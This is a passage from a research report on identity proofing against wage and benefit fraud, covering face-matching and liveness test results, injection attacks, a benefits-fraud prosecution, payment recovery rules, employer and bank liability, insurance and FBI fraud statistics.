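Like a voiceprint system, face-matching software can accept the wrong person or reject the right one. NIST requires that it match no more than one in 10,000 pairs of different people and reject no more than one in 100 pairs of the same person.

Face matching was the most successful part of the DHS tests, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The tests involved 1,632 volunteers and 16 products on ordinary smartphones. Ten products met all the minimum standards and five met all the stricter goals, but three rejected more than half of the image pairs that showed the same person.

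Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median product was 11 times as likely to accept an impostor who was demographically similar to the victim. This presumably means someone of the same sex and a similar age and skin tone. Only seven of the 16 products kept this error acceptably low. One vendor, Shufti, says its software made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 for impostors in general.

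The general figure covers a thief who uses a random stranger's document. For benefit accounts, the rate for impostors who resemble the document's owner is more relevant, because the thief may be the member's brother or daughter. Buyers should ask vendors for that rate separately.

### A mask in front of the camera, or false video behind it

A liveness check has to stop presentation attacks, in which someone holds a printed photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera. Active checks require the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn her head, while passive checks only analyse the picture. NIST requires remote services to let through fewer than 7% of presentation attacks.

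That limit is fairly loose. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, a criminal who tried ten times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a bad mask fails every time, but a service should still limit the number of tries and send repeated failures to a trained employee.

DHS tested six active and twelve passive products. In Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the six active products met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of the twelve passive ones did. Eight of the passive products rejected few enough real people to meet the standard, so most of them were convenient but insecure. The best products had these results:

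| Product | Type | Attacks accepted | Real people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| One anonymous product | active | 0% | about 6% |

Idemia's check took the user 23 seconds on average. Paravision's software took 2.3 seconds to analyse the picture, not counting the time to take it.

Accredited laboratories also certify products. *FIDO Certified Products* lists a 0.00% acceptance rate for impostor attacks in the laboratory test of iProov's Dynamic Liveness. The list is published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. The certificate runs until January 2028 and covers version 9.0.3, so a buyer should check that it applies to the version on offer. The 0.00% rate means only that none of the tested attacks worked.

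*Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes injection attacks, in which the criminal uses software that poses as a camera to feed in either a finished video of the victim or real camera footage that a face-swap program has altered on the way. A liveness check that looks for the edge of a screen or the texture of a mask will not find them, because the attack uses neither. The DHS tests measured presentation attacks, not injection, so a product that stops every mask in those tests may still do badly against injection.

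The 2025 NIST standard is the first version with controls for injection and forged media, according to NIST's *Let's Get Digital! Updated Digital Identity Guidelines Are Here*. They apply to every remote process that uses photos of documents, selfies or video calls:

- The service must use technical checks that the pictures come from a real camera, for example by detecting a virtual camera, a program that imitates a phone, or a phone whose built-in protections someone has removed.
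- It must analyse all submitted pictures and video for signs of forgery, test that analysis on real and fake material, and give its clients the error rates on request.
- It must send data only through secure channels that confirm who is at the other end.
- It should also verify the camera or device itself, and look for traces of known AI tools.
- On live video calls, trained staff must look for signs such as delays or mismatched skin tone, and ask for random movements, which may include passing an object in front of the face.

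The last rule is weaker than it sounds. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* found that, with one program, covering part of the face can make a face swap harder to detect. NIST acknowledges that liveness checks and live document capture make injection harder but can't always prevent it.

Device checks work no matter how realistic the fake is, as they do on phone calls. A service that accepts pictures only from its own app on an unmodified phone gives criminals fewer places to insert a face swap. But some honest people have old phones that fail these checks, so the service should offer anyone who fails another way to prove their identity instead of refusing them.

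Researchers are also testing whether a phone's motion sensors can help detect fake selfie videos. A person taking a selfie moves the phone slightly, and a fake video may not match that movement. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* collected 375 recordings from 30 people, but it tested only stand-ins for attacks, such as a phone lying still or motion data shifted in time. Its results therefore don't show how well the method would stop a real injection attack.

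### How often honest people fail

Remote identity checks perform much worse in ordinary rooms than in laboratory tests. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three models of smartphone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive liveness checks. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of real people. The researchers counted a product as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% of them on every phone.

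| Conditions | Products that stayed under 3% | Rejections predicted for a typical product |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff helping | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Good light, app takes the picture by itself | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Very low light, with staff helping | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One product rejected no one in office light, but it rejected 66% of people who used an iPhone in low light. A member who fails in the evening might pass the next morning in daylight, so the app should tell her that better light may help before it flags her for possible fraud.

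The best evidence on the whole process comes from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). The study was done with the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies. In it, 3,991 people photographed their documents and faces with their own phones, once for each of five products. One product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the fifth rejected 53.1%.

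These rates are far above NIST's 1% limit for face matching because each step adds its own errors. Suppose the document check rejects 10% of genuine applicants, the face comparison 1% and the liveness check 3%. If these errors are independent, about 14% of genuine applicants fail at least one check, so a vendor can meet the limit for each check and still reject that many.

The study probably understates the problem, since it left out everyone who gave up before trying all five products. But the products date from 2023 and 2024 and may have improved since. The published results don't show which step failed, so it's unclear whether better lighting instructions or better document software would help more.

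Error rates also differ between demographic groups. One of the five products rejected Black participants, and people with the darkest skin tones, at rates above 21.3%, compared with 15.8% for all its users. Fatima and colleagues call the best product equitable because every group's rejection rate was within 4.5 percentage points of the average. By that standard, a group with a 14% rejection rate would count as equal to one with 7%. NIST sets a stricter limit for the biometric part of the check, where no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate.

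Age matters especially for retirement accounts. Paravision, which sells a passive liveness check, says DHS found higher error rates among older users of some active checks. Paravision has a commercial interest in this comparison, but a recordkeeper can easily test the claim on its own retired members.

### A curly wig and 180 claims

Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey got past a selfie check without AI. Between October 2020 and December 2021, he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, which used a private company, ID.me, to check claimants' identities. He filed them with names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. The state approved dozens of the claims, and its bank mailed debit cards to addresses he controlled. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California (*New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*), he sought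 more than $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million. His sentence, in May 2023, also covered a separate fraud involving government loans.

The criminal complaint describes false driver's licences and photos of Jaklitsch in a curly wig. InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* quotes an affidavit saying that he looked the same in at least 78 claims, "regardless of the ID theft victim's age or sex". The evidence grade is "no synthetic media reported".

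Jaklitsch put his own photo on forged documents. His selfie matched because both pictures showed him, and the details matched the records because they belonged to real people. A better face matcher or liveness check would only have confirmed more reliably that he was the person in the photo. A strong document check might have caught him, and so might a comparison with the photos that the licensing offices held.

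ID.me identified him through its own investigation and referred the case to federal agents. In a statement that Axios linked to, the company said he had registered more than 300 devices and phone numbers in other people's names. It also described a step used only to prevent identity theft, separate from comparing the selfie with the document. This step appears to have been a search for the same face under other names. That is the obvious way to notice one man in 78 claims, because a reviewer who sees one claim at a time may find nothing odd.

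NIST permits these searches after a privacy assessment. The software must not wrongly find a match in more than one in 1,000 searches, and a person must review any match before the service refuses someone, because it may be a twin or lookalike. The search works less well against face swaps, because a criminal can use a different face for every claim. The service then has to look for other repeated details, such as a device, phone number or postal address.

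### Linking the result to a device

Identity proofing is of little use later unless the service ties it to something the real person holds, a step NIST calls binding. The applicant can enrol her own phone or security key, receive one by post at a confirmed address, or collect one in person. If she does this in a later session, the service must first confirm that she is the same person, either with a long one-time code or by comparing her face or another biometric with the one recorded during proofing. NIST also recommends that she enrol at least two devices, so that she can still log in if she loses one. The service must keep a record of every device it has bound to an account.

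A careless help desk can undo even the strictest proofing when an employee later asks to add or replace a device. The service should require the strongest login already on the account before it adds a device. If the employee has lost that login, she should go through proofing again, and the service should compare the result with the original record. Without that comparison, a criminal with a good forged licence could pass proofing as if applying for the first time and take over the employee's account.

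### What a better check can't fix

A real person can pass every identity check on a criminal's behalf. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a victim who submits her documents to someone posing as a possible employer. The criminal ends up with an account in her name, although her face, licence and phone are all genuine. A trained employee may notice signs of distress or coaching on a video call, and the notice sent after identity proofing may alert her. Neither helps if the person is a paid accomplice. The employer or recordkeeper then has to rely on later safeguards, such as a hold on payouts or a report showing that several people's wages are going to one account.

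An insider can bypass document and selfie checks. NIST requires identity-proofing services to guard against collusion by staff who take part in proofing, and employers need the same protection against their own HR staff and managers. The managers at Telekom Malaysia's subsidiary allegedly provided an impostor for the exit interview, and people in their position might also have provided his documents.

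Identity proofing also ends before most account takeovers begin. The criminal group Storm-2755 stole the sessions of employees who had already logged in, so it did not have to pass the earlier checks. A selfie check whenever someone changes a bank account would make such theft harder, but it would also reject some honest employees, and the callback is cheaper.

In what NIST calls synthetic identity fraud, a criminal invents a person and over time builds up genuine records for them, for instance by opening a credit card in that name to create a credit file. (The complaint against Jaklitsch used the same term for false photos attached to real people.) Comparing a face with an official photo makes it harder to use an invented identity, because an invented person should have no such photo. This fraud doesn't directly threaten an existing member's savings, but a criminal can use it to claim new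 benefits, put a ghost employee on the payroll or open the bank account that receives stolen wages.

Finally, a person whose identity is correctly verified may still be mistaken about the facts. Paolo Molesini, the chairman of Fideuram, would have passed every test in the NIST standard, even though the deal was false.

### Where proofing helps

Proofing protects the four points of entry unequally:

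| Point of entry | Protection | When to use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive orders a payment | very little | hardly ever | a deceived executive, orders by phone or chat |
| The help desk restores access | strong | when an employee has lost every device | a worker who skips it, a forged document |
| An employee changes a wage account | moderate | at hiring, and after a full login reset | stolen sessions, ghost employees |
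| A member asks for a benefit payout | strong | at first online registration, and when all contact details have changed | a member under pressure, a relative with her phone |

For the first row, a company would do better to spend the money on callbacks and a second approver. For the other three, identity proofing works best as a way to verify people who can't answer a callback.

### Who pays for the errors

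If a recordkeeper put 1,000 honest members through online proofing, the best product would reject 105 of them and the worst 531, at the rates Fatima and colleagues found. If a trained employee earning $40 an hour needed 20 minutes to help each one, the recordkeeper would spend 35 hours, or $1,400, with the best product and 177 hours, or about $7,100, with the worst. The 20 minutes and the wage are assumptions, but a cheap product could easily cost more in staff time than it saves.

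If the recordkeeper has no such employees, the burden falls on members. During the pandemic, some people waited days for ID.me to verify their identity before they could receive unemployment benefits. PYMNTS's *US Jobless Claim Fraud A Boon To Identification Companies* cites former ID.me workers who told Reuters that non-English speakers, older people and people of colour were among those who waited. Those workers saw only part of the operation, but the groups they named are also the ones most likely to need help with a selfie app.

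Some people can't start the process because they have no current document, smartphone or fixed address. For them, NIST describes trusted referees, who are trained staff who can judge unusual cases, and applicant references, who vouch for a person they know. A reference must first pass proofing at the same level or higher. NIST recommends that services offer referees but doesn't require it.

The routes open to applicants who fail the selfie check have to be about as secure as the main one, or criminals will fail the selfie on purpose. NIST requires comparable assurance overall, and says that a referee who takes over after a failed fraud check must see a summary of what failed. A referee who knows that the applicant's phone number is two days old will ask better questions than one who knows only that the selfie failed.

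Collecting selfies also creates a risk, because a member can replace a stolen password but not her face, and a leaked selfie next to a picture of her licence could help another impostor. NYCLU (2024), a civil liberties group that sued for New York's records on the subject, raised privacy concerns about the video selfies that the state's unemployment applicants had to upload to ID.me. NIST requires services to get explicit consent, publish how long they keep biometric data and have a process for deleting them. It recommends, but does not require, deletion on request.

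Shorter storage is practical. In the study by Fatima and colleagues, the vendors had to delete all data within 24 hours of each check. A recordkeeper can ask for similar terms and keep only the result, the date and the type of document. It would then be unable to search for one face under many names, and would have no picture to compare with a member who later loses all her devices. For a payroll office that can ask a supervisor to identify an employee, deletion is probably the better choice. A state agency that pays strangers has a stronger reason to keep the pictures for a fixed period, if it tells applicants and offers them a way to prove their identity without a selfie.

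## Recovering the money and deciding who bears the loss

Once a payment has reached a criminal's account, the victim's bank has to ask the receiving bank to return it. The receiving bank can often refuse, and the criminal may already have moved the money. The victim therefore has to report the theft within hours, and may later have to argue with a bank, an insurer or an employee over who bears the loss.

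### The first hours

Someone should make the first call on this list at once, while colleagues start on the others.

1. **Call the bank that sent the money** and ask its fraud team to recall the payment. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) also advises victims to request a hold harmless letter or letter of indemnity, a promise to cover the receiving bank if returning the money turns out to be wrong. The receiving bank may otherwise worry that its own customer will sue. Nacha's *Responding to Credit-Push Payments Fraud* (2024) warns employers to expect such a request, so somebody with authority to sign should stay within reach.
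2. **Report the theft to the police.** In the United States, this means a complaint to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), with the full transaction details, whatever the amount. Nacha's checklist leaves this step to the later review, which is too late, because the FBI's recovery team can ask the receiving bank for a freeze.
3. **Cut off the criminal's access** by ending all sessions, resetting the login and removing any device he added.
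4. **Restore the old bank details and look for other victims.** Nacha leaves the search for other payments to the later review too, but every stolen payment has its own deadlines.
5. **Pay the employee** into an account she has confirmed on a callback, or by cheque.
6. **Preserve the evidence**, including call recordings, login records and emails. Phone systems may delete recordings automatically, as Social Security's did after 60 days. A recording may be the only way to find out whether a caller used a voice clone.

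A second set of criminals may then contact the victim and offer to recover the money. The FBI warns that scammers pose as IC3 staff to people who have already lost money, and use AI-generated videos to promote the fraud. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, puts 2025 losses to recovery scams of all kinds at about $1.4 billion, from more than 10,500 complaints. An offer to recover stolen money needs the same callback check as a payment order.

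### How much the FBI freezes

The best official figures, in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), cover cases in which the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asked banks to freeze stolen money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives the losses on transfers within the United States, and subtracting them from the total gives the losses on transfers abroad.

| Cases in 2025 | Number | Amount lost | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
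|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Transfers abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |
| Victims aged 60 or over (included above) | 642 | $65 million | $33 million | 50% |

These rates overstate an ordinary victim's chances. The team acts only on complaints that meet its criteria, and it took on 3,900 cases in a year when IC3 received 24,768 complaints about business email fraud alone. The average loss in the team's cases was about $300,000, far more than a paycheck. A freeze only stops the money from moving, and the victim may still wait a long time to get it back.

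The FBI publishes no separate recovery rate for payroll redirection. The limited evidence on small deposits shows much lower recovery rates than for large transfers. Social Security had recovered about a tenth of the payments that thieves redirected by phone in late 2023, and a Maine hospital got back less than 1% of one physician's stolen pay. Fideuram recovered roughly €53 million of €95 million, which is close to the FBI's rate for large transfers.

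### Where the money goes

Criminals rarely leave stolen money in the first account. In account takeovers, the FBI says, they quickly wire it to other accounts, many linked to cryptocurrency wallets. One takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous payments to accounts at several banks, so the victim's bank may have to request dozens of recalls.

In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri wired $1.3 million to a false account. The account's owner was also a fraud victim, and the criminals had told him to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI team froze the account and alerted its partners in Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent $6 million to the same account. Because a victim's report had led to the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the city's payment, and the sending bank was able to recall it.

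Recovering the money also depends partly on luck. In August 2025, home buyers lost $449,000, and their lawyers made no progress with the receiving bank. After the buyers complained to IC3, the FBI team requested a freeze, and the full amount was still in the account.

### Reversing a wage deposit and recalling a wire

A reversal is different from a recall, though people use the terms interchangeably. A reversal is a new ACH entry that takes the money back out of the receiving account without needing the account holder's consent. A recall is a request from one bank to another to return the money. Once the receiving bank has accepted a wire, the sending bank can normally only request its return.

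| Route | Time limit | What the receiving bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of a wage deposit | must reach the receiving bank within 5 banking days of settlement | process it, unless the account is closed or would be overdrawn |
| Request to return a wage deposit | none, but the money may go at any moment | answer within 10 banking days; it may refuse |
| Return on the receiving bank's own initiative | by the opening of the second banking day after settlement | nothing; it may choose to return the money |
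| Recall of a wire | none, but the money may go at any moment | usually nothing unless it agrees |

The exceptions in the first row come from Stockman Bank's *Reversals*. They matter here because a thief's account is often empty or closed by the time the reversal arrives.

The employer may not be able to reverse the payment. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* limits reversals to a few mistakes, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong receiver, and training slides from Macha, a payments association, say that no other reason is allowed. Nacha classes redirected wages as payments that the employer authorised under False Pretenses, even when the criminal broke into the payroll system, and it is unclear whether such a payment counts as sent to a wrong receiver. The employer should ask its bank instead of sending a reversal itself, since the receiving bank can return an improper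 one and Nacha can penalise the sender.

The request for return is the safer route. Since October 2024, the sending bank has been able to make one for any reason, and since April 2025 the receiving bank has had to reply within ten banking days. Marsh (2023), in *RMAG Guidance on ODFI Credit-Push Fraud Response Checklists*, suggests that the sending bank first find out whether the funds are still available, then ask for a hold, and then work out the indemnity and the method of return. That order makes sense because a thief could easily empty an unfrozen account before the receiving bank has to reply.

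### What the 2026 rules ask of the receiving bank

Nacha's fraud-monitoring rule has applied since 20 March 2026 to banks that received more than 10 million ACH payments in 2023, and since 22 June to all others. Each bank must have a detection procedure, decide how to handle the payments it flags, and review the procedure at least once a year. Nacha suggests looking for several payroll or benefit payments arriving close together, or an unusually large deposit, particularly in a new or long-dormant account.

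The bank doesn't have to examine every payment. If its checks flag a deposit, it can delay access to the money while it contacts the sending bank, and return the deposit within the two-day limit. It can't delay deposits just because it hasn't checked them yet.

The "PAYROLL" label makes such checks easier, and Nacha also expects it to help banks decide whose wages to release early. Early release gives a thief more time to move stolen wages before the employee checks her account on payday. A cautious bank could use the label to withhold early access when a new account receives its first wages.

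Neither rule changes who bears the loss. Nacha explicitly says that the monitoring rule leaves rights under the commercial code unchanged, so an employer can't assume that the receiving bank owes it the money just because the bank missed an obvious fraud.

### Wages: the employer usually pays again

The clearest American ruling comes from Maine. In June 2018, about 600 employees of a hospital in Bangor received a phishing email that linked to a fake version of its payroll website. Criminals used the stolen logins to redirect the pay of eleven people, including Deanna Dorsey, an anesthesiologist. Two other physicians reported missing pay on payday, and the hospital told its bank and the FBI. Dorsey got back only $79.65 of her $8,432.98, and the hospital refused to pay the rest. There are no reports that the criminals used synthetic media.

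The hospital argued that it had paid the account chosen with Dorsey's login, as agreed. It relied on a form she had signed, which read in part, "I am responsible for all activities if someone else uses my username and password." In the Maine Business and Consumer Docket's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, the judge found no evidence that the form was a binding contract, and added that a private contract could not override the wage laws anyway.

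The Maine Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, agreed that Dorsey should win, holding in *Deanna Dorsey v. Northern Light Health et al* (2022) that an employer hasn't paid wages until the employee actually possesses them. Software vendor Jibble's *Anesthesiologist Wins $25K in Payroll Fraud Case* gives the total award as more than $25,000, about three times the missing pay.

The court didn't decide whether an employee who ignores obvious warnings could lose her claim, because the hospital chose not to argue that Dorsey was careless. The ruling also binds only Maine's courts.

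Federal law supports the same conclusion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Free and clear" payment; "kickbacks"* (2012), an employer has not paid wages until it has paid them "finally and unconditionally". The rule mainly targets employers who take back part of the pay, so applying it to theft by an outsider is an inference. It is also part of minimum wage and overtime law, so a claim for 80 unpaid hours at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour would be worth $580, however high the salary.

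State law usually matters more because it can cover the full wage. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Free and clear payment; kickbacks* (2025) copies the federal wording, and other states have their own rules on direct deposit. If an employee clicked on a link, her employer should be equally careful about deducting the loss from her later pay. Mondaq's *Everything You Need to Know About Payroll Diversion* gives Canadian employers the same warning and recommends consulting an employment lawyer first.

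### Company wires: who gave the order?

American states have adopted Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs wires between businesses and their banks. Under it, who bears the loss depends largely on whether an employee or a thief gave the bank the order.

If a finance employee sends a wire because a cloned voice told her to, the company has normally authorised the payment and bears the loss. Victims of executive impersonation therefore seldom recover anything from their own bank unless somebody freezes the money.

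If a thief logs in to the company's bank account and sends the wire himself, the company did not authorise it. But under the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, the order still counts as the company's if both sides had agreed on a security procedure (such as a login code, a callback or dual approval), the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. Otherwise, the bank generally has to refund the money. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* refers more precisely to the bank's own obligations under the procedure.

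Two court cases show that who bears the loss can depend on the security procedures a bank uses or offers. Thieves took more than $588,000 from Patco, a construction company in Maine, in 2009. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable, partly because the bank asked its security questions so often that thieves had many chances to capture the answers. In the other case, an escrow company in Missouri had turned down its bank's offer of dual approval before thieves wired out $440,000. The bank won on appeal in 2014. A company that refuses dual approval may therefore give up a claim against its bank.

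### Retirement accounts: a test of care

Federal law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, even if the bank was careful. Similar limits protect many bank accounts, but not money that a financial institution holds in trust, as it typically does for a 401(k). Knutsson, a Fox News columnist, notes that a member who loses retirement savings therefore can't rely on the protections that apply to cards.

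The member must rely on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on private pension plans. Anyone with discretion over a plan's management or assets is a fiduciary, who must act solely in the members' interest and as carefully as a prudent person familiar with such matters would. A fiduciary who breaches this duty is personally liable for the resulting loss. So the member has to show that somebody was careless, which a cardholder doesn't have to do.

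Plein argues that if the employer's own staff approve a fraudulent payout, the employer is liable and the recordkeeper is not, because recordkeepers only follow instructions. Courts haven't applied this so neatly when the thief got in through the recordkeeper:

- Heide Bartnett, a former employee of Abbott Laboratories, lost $245,000 after a thief used the "forgot password" feature on the plan's website. In 2020 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed her claims against Abbott but let those against the recordkeeper, Alight, continue.
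- In Paula Disberry's case, the judge let the claims against both Alight and the employer's benefits committee go ahead.
- Thieves took about $400,000 from the account of Jess Leventhal, a Pennsylvania lawyer, in his own firm's plan. A federal judge let him sue the plan's administrator and the bank that held the money. In 2020 the judge also let them seek a contribution from Leventhal and his firm, whose careless computer security they blamed for the theft.

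These were all early rulings on which claims could proceed, and none divided a loss between the parties. Disberry's settlement is confidential, so it gives other members little idea of what to expect. The Pennsylvania ruling should mainly concern owners of small firms, who may be both a member and a fiduciary, because an ordinary employee has no duty to run the plan.

Many recordkeepers promise to restore stolen savings, but these guarantees have conditions. Plein says that they may cover a break-in to the recordkeeper's own systems but probably not an "off-system" deception, such as a deepfake used to persuade the employer to approve a payout. They also commonly exclude members who shared their login or were slow to report the theft. An employer should ask for the full terms and ask the recordkeeper who pays if a caller deceives the call centre and the member did nothing wrong.

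### What insurance covers

A company's crime insurance may not cover a theft by deepfake. Many policies exclude losses from a "voluntary parting" with money, meaning that the company handed it over itself, even if it was tricked. Some also cover computer fraud, but courts have disagreed about whether that includes tricking an employee into sending money.

The software company Medidata lost about $4.8 million when an employee made a wire transfer after receiving emails that seemed to come from its president and a call from a supposed lawyer. In 2018, a federal appeals court in New York held that Medidata's computer fraud insurance covered the loss because the criminals had manipulated the email system to show the president's name. Two years earlier, another appeals court had ruled against the oil company Apache. The fraud in that case began with a phone call, and the court considered the email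 that followed incidental. A voice clone on an ordinary phone call looks more like the Apache case, so computer fraud insurance may not cover it.

Insurers sell social engineering cover for this kind of fraud. It often has a much lower limit than the rest of the policy, and it may pay only if staff called back to verify the request. Some insurers now mention deepfakes explicitly. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition introduced an endorsement, an addition to the policy, that covers transfer instructions sent using deepfakes. Before paying for similar wording, a company should check whether it covers stolen money or only costs such as legal help and publicity. The company should also check whether it would have to prove that the voice was synthetic, which could be impossible without a recording.

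Insurance for retirement plans needs a separate check. The fidelity bond that ERISA requires covers dishonesty by people who handle the plan's money, so it doesn't normally pay for theft by an outsider. Plein also advises employers to check their cyber and fiduciary liability policies for social engineering exclusions.

### The British rule and whom it leaves out

Britain makes banks bear more of the loss. Since October 2024, customers tricked into sending money to criminals can usually reclaim up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. This gives receiving banks a direct financial reason to look for criminals' accounts, which Nacha's rules don't give receiving banks.

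Knutsson describes how a caller posing as a federal fraud investigator persuaded Barry Heitin, a retired American lawyer, to move $740,000 out of his retirement accounts. In Britain, Heitin could probably have reclaimed a small part of the money.

Britain's reimbursement rule would do little for most victims of payroll and executive fraud. It covers only individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, so a larger company deceived by someone impersonating its chief executive gets nothing under it. The rule also applies only to payments made within Britain through Faster Payments or CHAPS. Most British wages go through another system, Bacs, so even a tiny employer may be unable to reclaim a redirected salary.

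### A $3,000 paycheck

Suppose a company pays its staff on a Friday, and at 9 a.m. an employee calls to say her $3,000 has not arrived. The payroll clerk sees that her bank details changed ten days earlier. The clerk calls her back on the number that was on file before the change, and she says she never asked for it.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9:15 | calls its bank, asks for a hold and a return, and offers to sign an indemnity |
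| 9:30 | ends the employee's sessions, removes unknown devices and restores her old bank details |
| 9:45 | lists every other recent bank change and calls those employees |
| 10:15 | files the IC3 complaint and saves login records, emails and any call recordings |
| by 3 p.m. | pays her $3,000 by cheque or same-day transfer |

If the receiving bank decides on its own to return the deposit, the money must be back by the time banks open on Tuesday, so in practice the bank has to act on Monday. If the company's bank concludes that a reversal is allowed, it must arrive by the following Friday. The receiving bank must answer the return request within two weeks.

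The company should budget for recovering none of the money. Applying the FBI's 61% rate for domestic transfers gives about $1,830, but that rate comes mostly from far larger transfers, and the Maine hospital recovered almost none of Dorsey's pay despite learning of the theft on payday. Insurance probably won't cover the loss either, because the deductible is likely to exceed $3,000.

The theft costs the company $3,120, including three hours of staff time at $40 an hour. That would pay for 780 callbacks at the $4 each estimated earlier. If the company refused to pay the employee and lost in court on terms like Dorsey's, it would owe about $9,000 before legal fees. Payroll should also record the second payment as a replacement, not as new wages, or the employee could be taxed twice on the same pay.

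## How common these frauds are, and what AI agents may change

No police force or government agency appears to publish a count of wages or benefits stolen with synthetic media. The best official figures come from the FBI, whose complaint centre, IC3, received about a million complaints in 2025. Those complaints cover far more than payroll fraud, and the figures on AI depend on how complaints are labelled.

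### What the FBI counts

The FBI assigns each complaint to one type of crime. The closest type to the frauds in this report is business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate business email, phone numbers or online meetings to get someone to send money. It includes false orders sent in the name of executives and false bank details sent in the name of suppliers.

| Complaints to IC3 in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
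|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Any type, with a reference to AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Business email compromise, with a reference to AI | 135 | $30.3 million |

About one in 180 complaints of business email compromise therefore mentioned AI, with about 1% of the losses.

IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. Its analysts review complaints where appropriate, but they depend on what the victim wrote. The total therefore includes a complaint from a clerk who writes that the caller "must have been AI", but misses one from a clerk who never doubted a cloned voice. The label also covers chatbot-written messages and probably fake investments in AI companies. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud*, an article for business customers,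 nevertheless describes the total as "over 22,000 reports of scams involving AI-generated voice or video".

The figure of 135 is probably too low. The FBI believes many victims of investment fraud don't realise that criminals used AI, and the same must be true of some deceived finance staff. The Manhattan prosecutors accuse one group of stealing $129 million, four times the AI-related losses from business email compromise for all of 2025. Some of those thefts happened in other years or abroad, but some victims may also have reported a false executive without mentioning AI, or not reported the theft at all.

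The average loss across the 135 complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. A few very large thefts could account for the difference, so it is weak evidence that AI makes these frauds bigger.

### The missing payroll figure

The FBI's report on 2025 has no separate category for payroll redirection. A case could be counted as business email compromise, phishing, identity theft or a personal data breach, depending on how the criminal got in and how the victim described it.

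The latest separate count of payroll diversion by email appears to be in the FBI alert *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam*. Between January 2018 and June 2019, IC3 received 1,053 complaints about emails that asked HR or payroll to change an employee's bank details. Losses totaled $8.3 million, or $7,904 per complaint. The count left out cases in which criminals logged in and changed the details themselves, as Storm-2657 did.

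The alert also reported that these losses grew by more than 815% over the 18 months. The FBI explained that there had been hardly any reports before January 2018, so almost any number of later complaints would have produced a very large percentage increase.

A newer count covers account takeover, including payroll and health savings accounts. In November 2025 the FBI reported more than 5,100 complaints since January, with losses above $262 million. Its annual report, published in 2026, gives about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses for the full year. The full-year complaint count is lower than the November one, perhaps because analysts moved some complaints to other categories. Neither document shows how much of the money was wages.

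### Growth figures from companies that sell detection

Vendors publish much more dramatic numbers. Pindrop, which sells software that detects fake voices, has given three figures for 2024. Fitzgerald (2025), writing for the company, reports a 680% rise in "deepfake activity", while the press release for the same research reports a 1,300% rise in "deepfake fraud". Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports an 880% rise in "deepfake attacks". Another vendor, Shufti, projects a 495% rise in deepfake identity fraud for 2026, according to Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026).

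| Source | What grew | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | deepfake activity | 2024 | 680% |
| Pindrop | deepfake attacks | 2024 | 880% |
| Pindrop | deepfake fraud | 2024 | 1,300% |
| Pindrop | "AI fraud", meaning fraud by a non-live voice | 2025 | 1,210% |
| Shufti, in Security Management | deepfake identity fraud | 2026, projected | 495% |

These percentages can't be added because they measure overlapping things, and comparing them is also risky. An attack is not necessarily a successful fraud, and "non-live" could include a replayed recording that involves no AI. Each company counts only what its own software detects among its own customers. If it improves the software or signs up a bank that criminals often call, its total rises even if criminals have changed nothing. Pindrop notes in its *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) that some synthetic voices are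 harmless.

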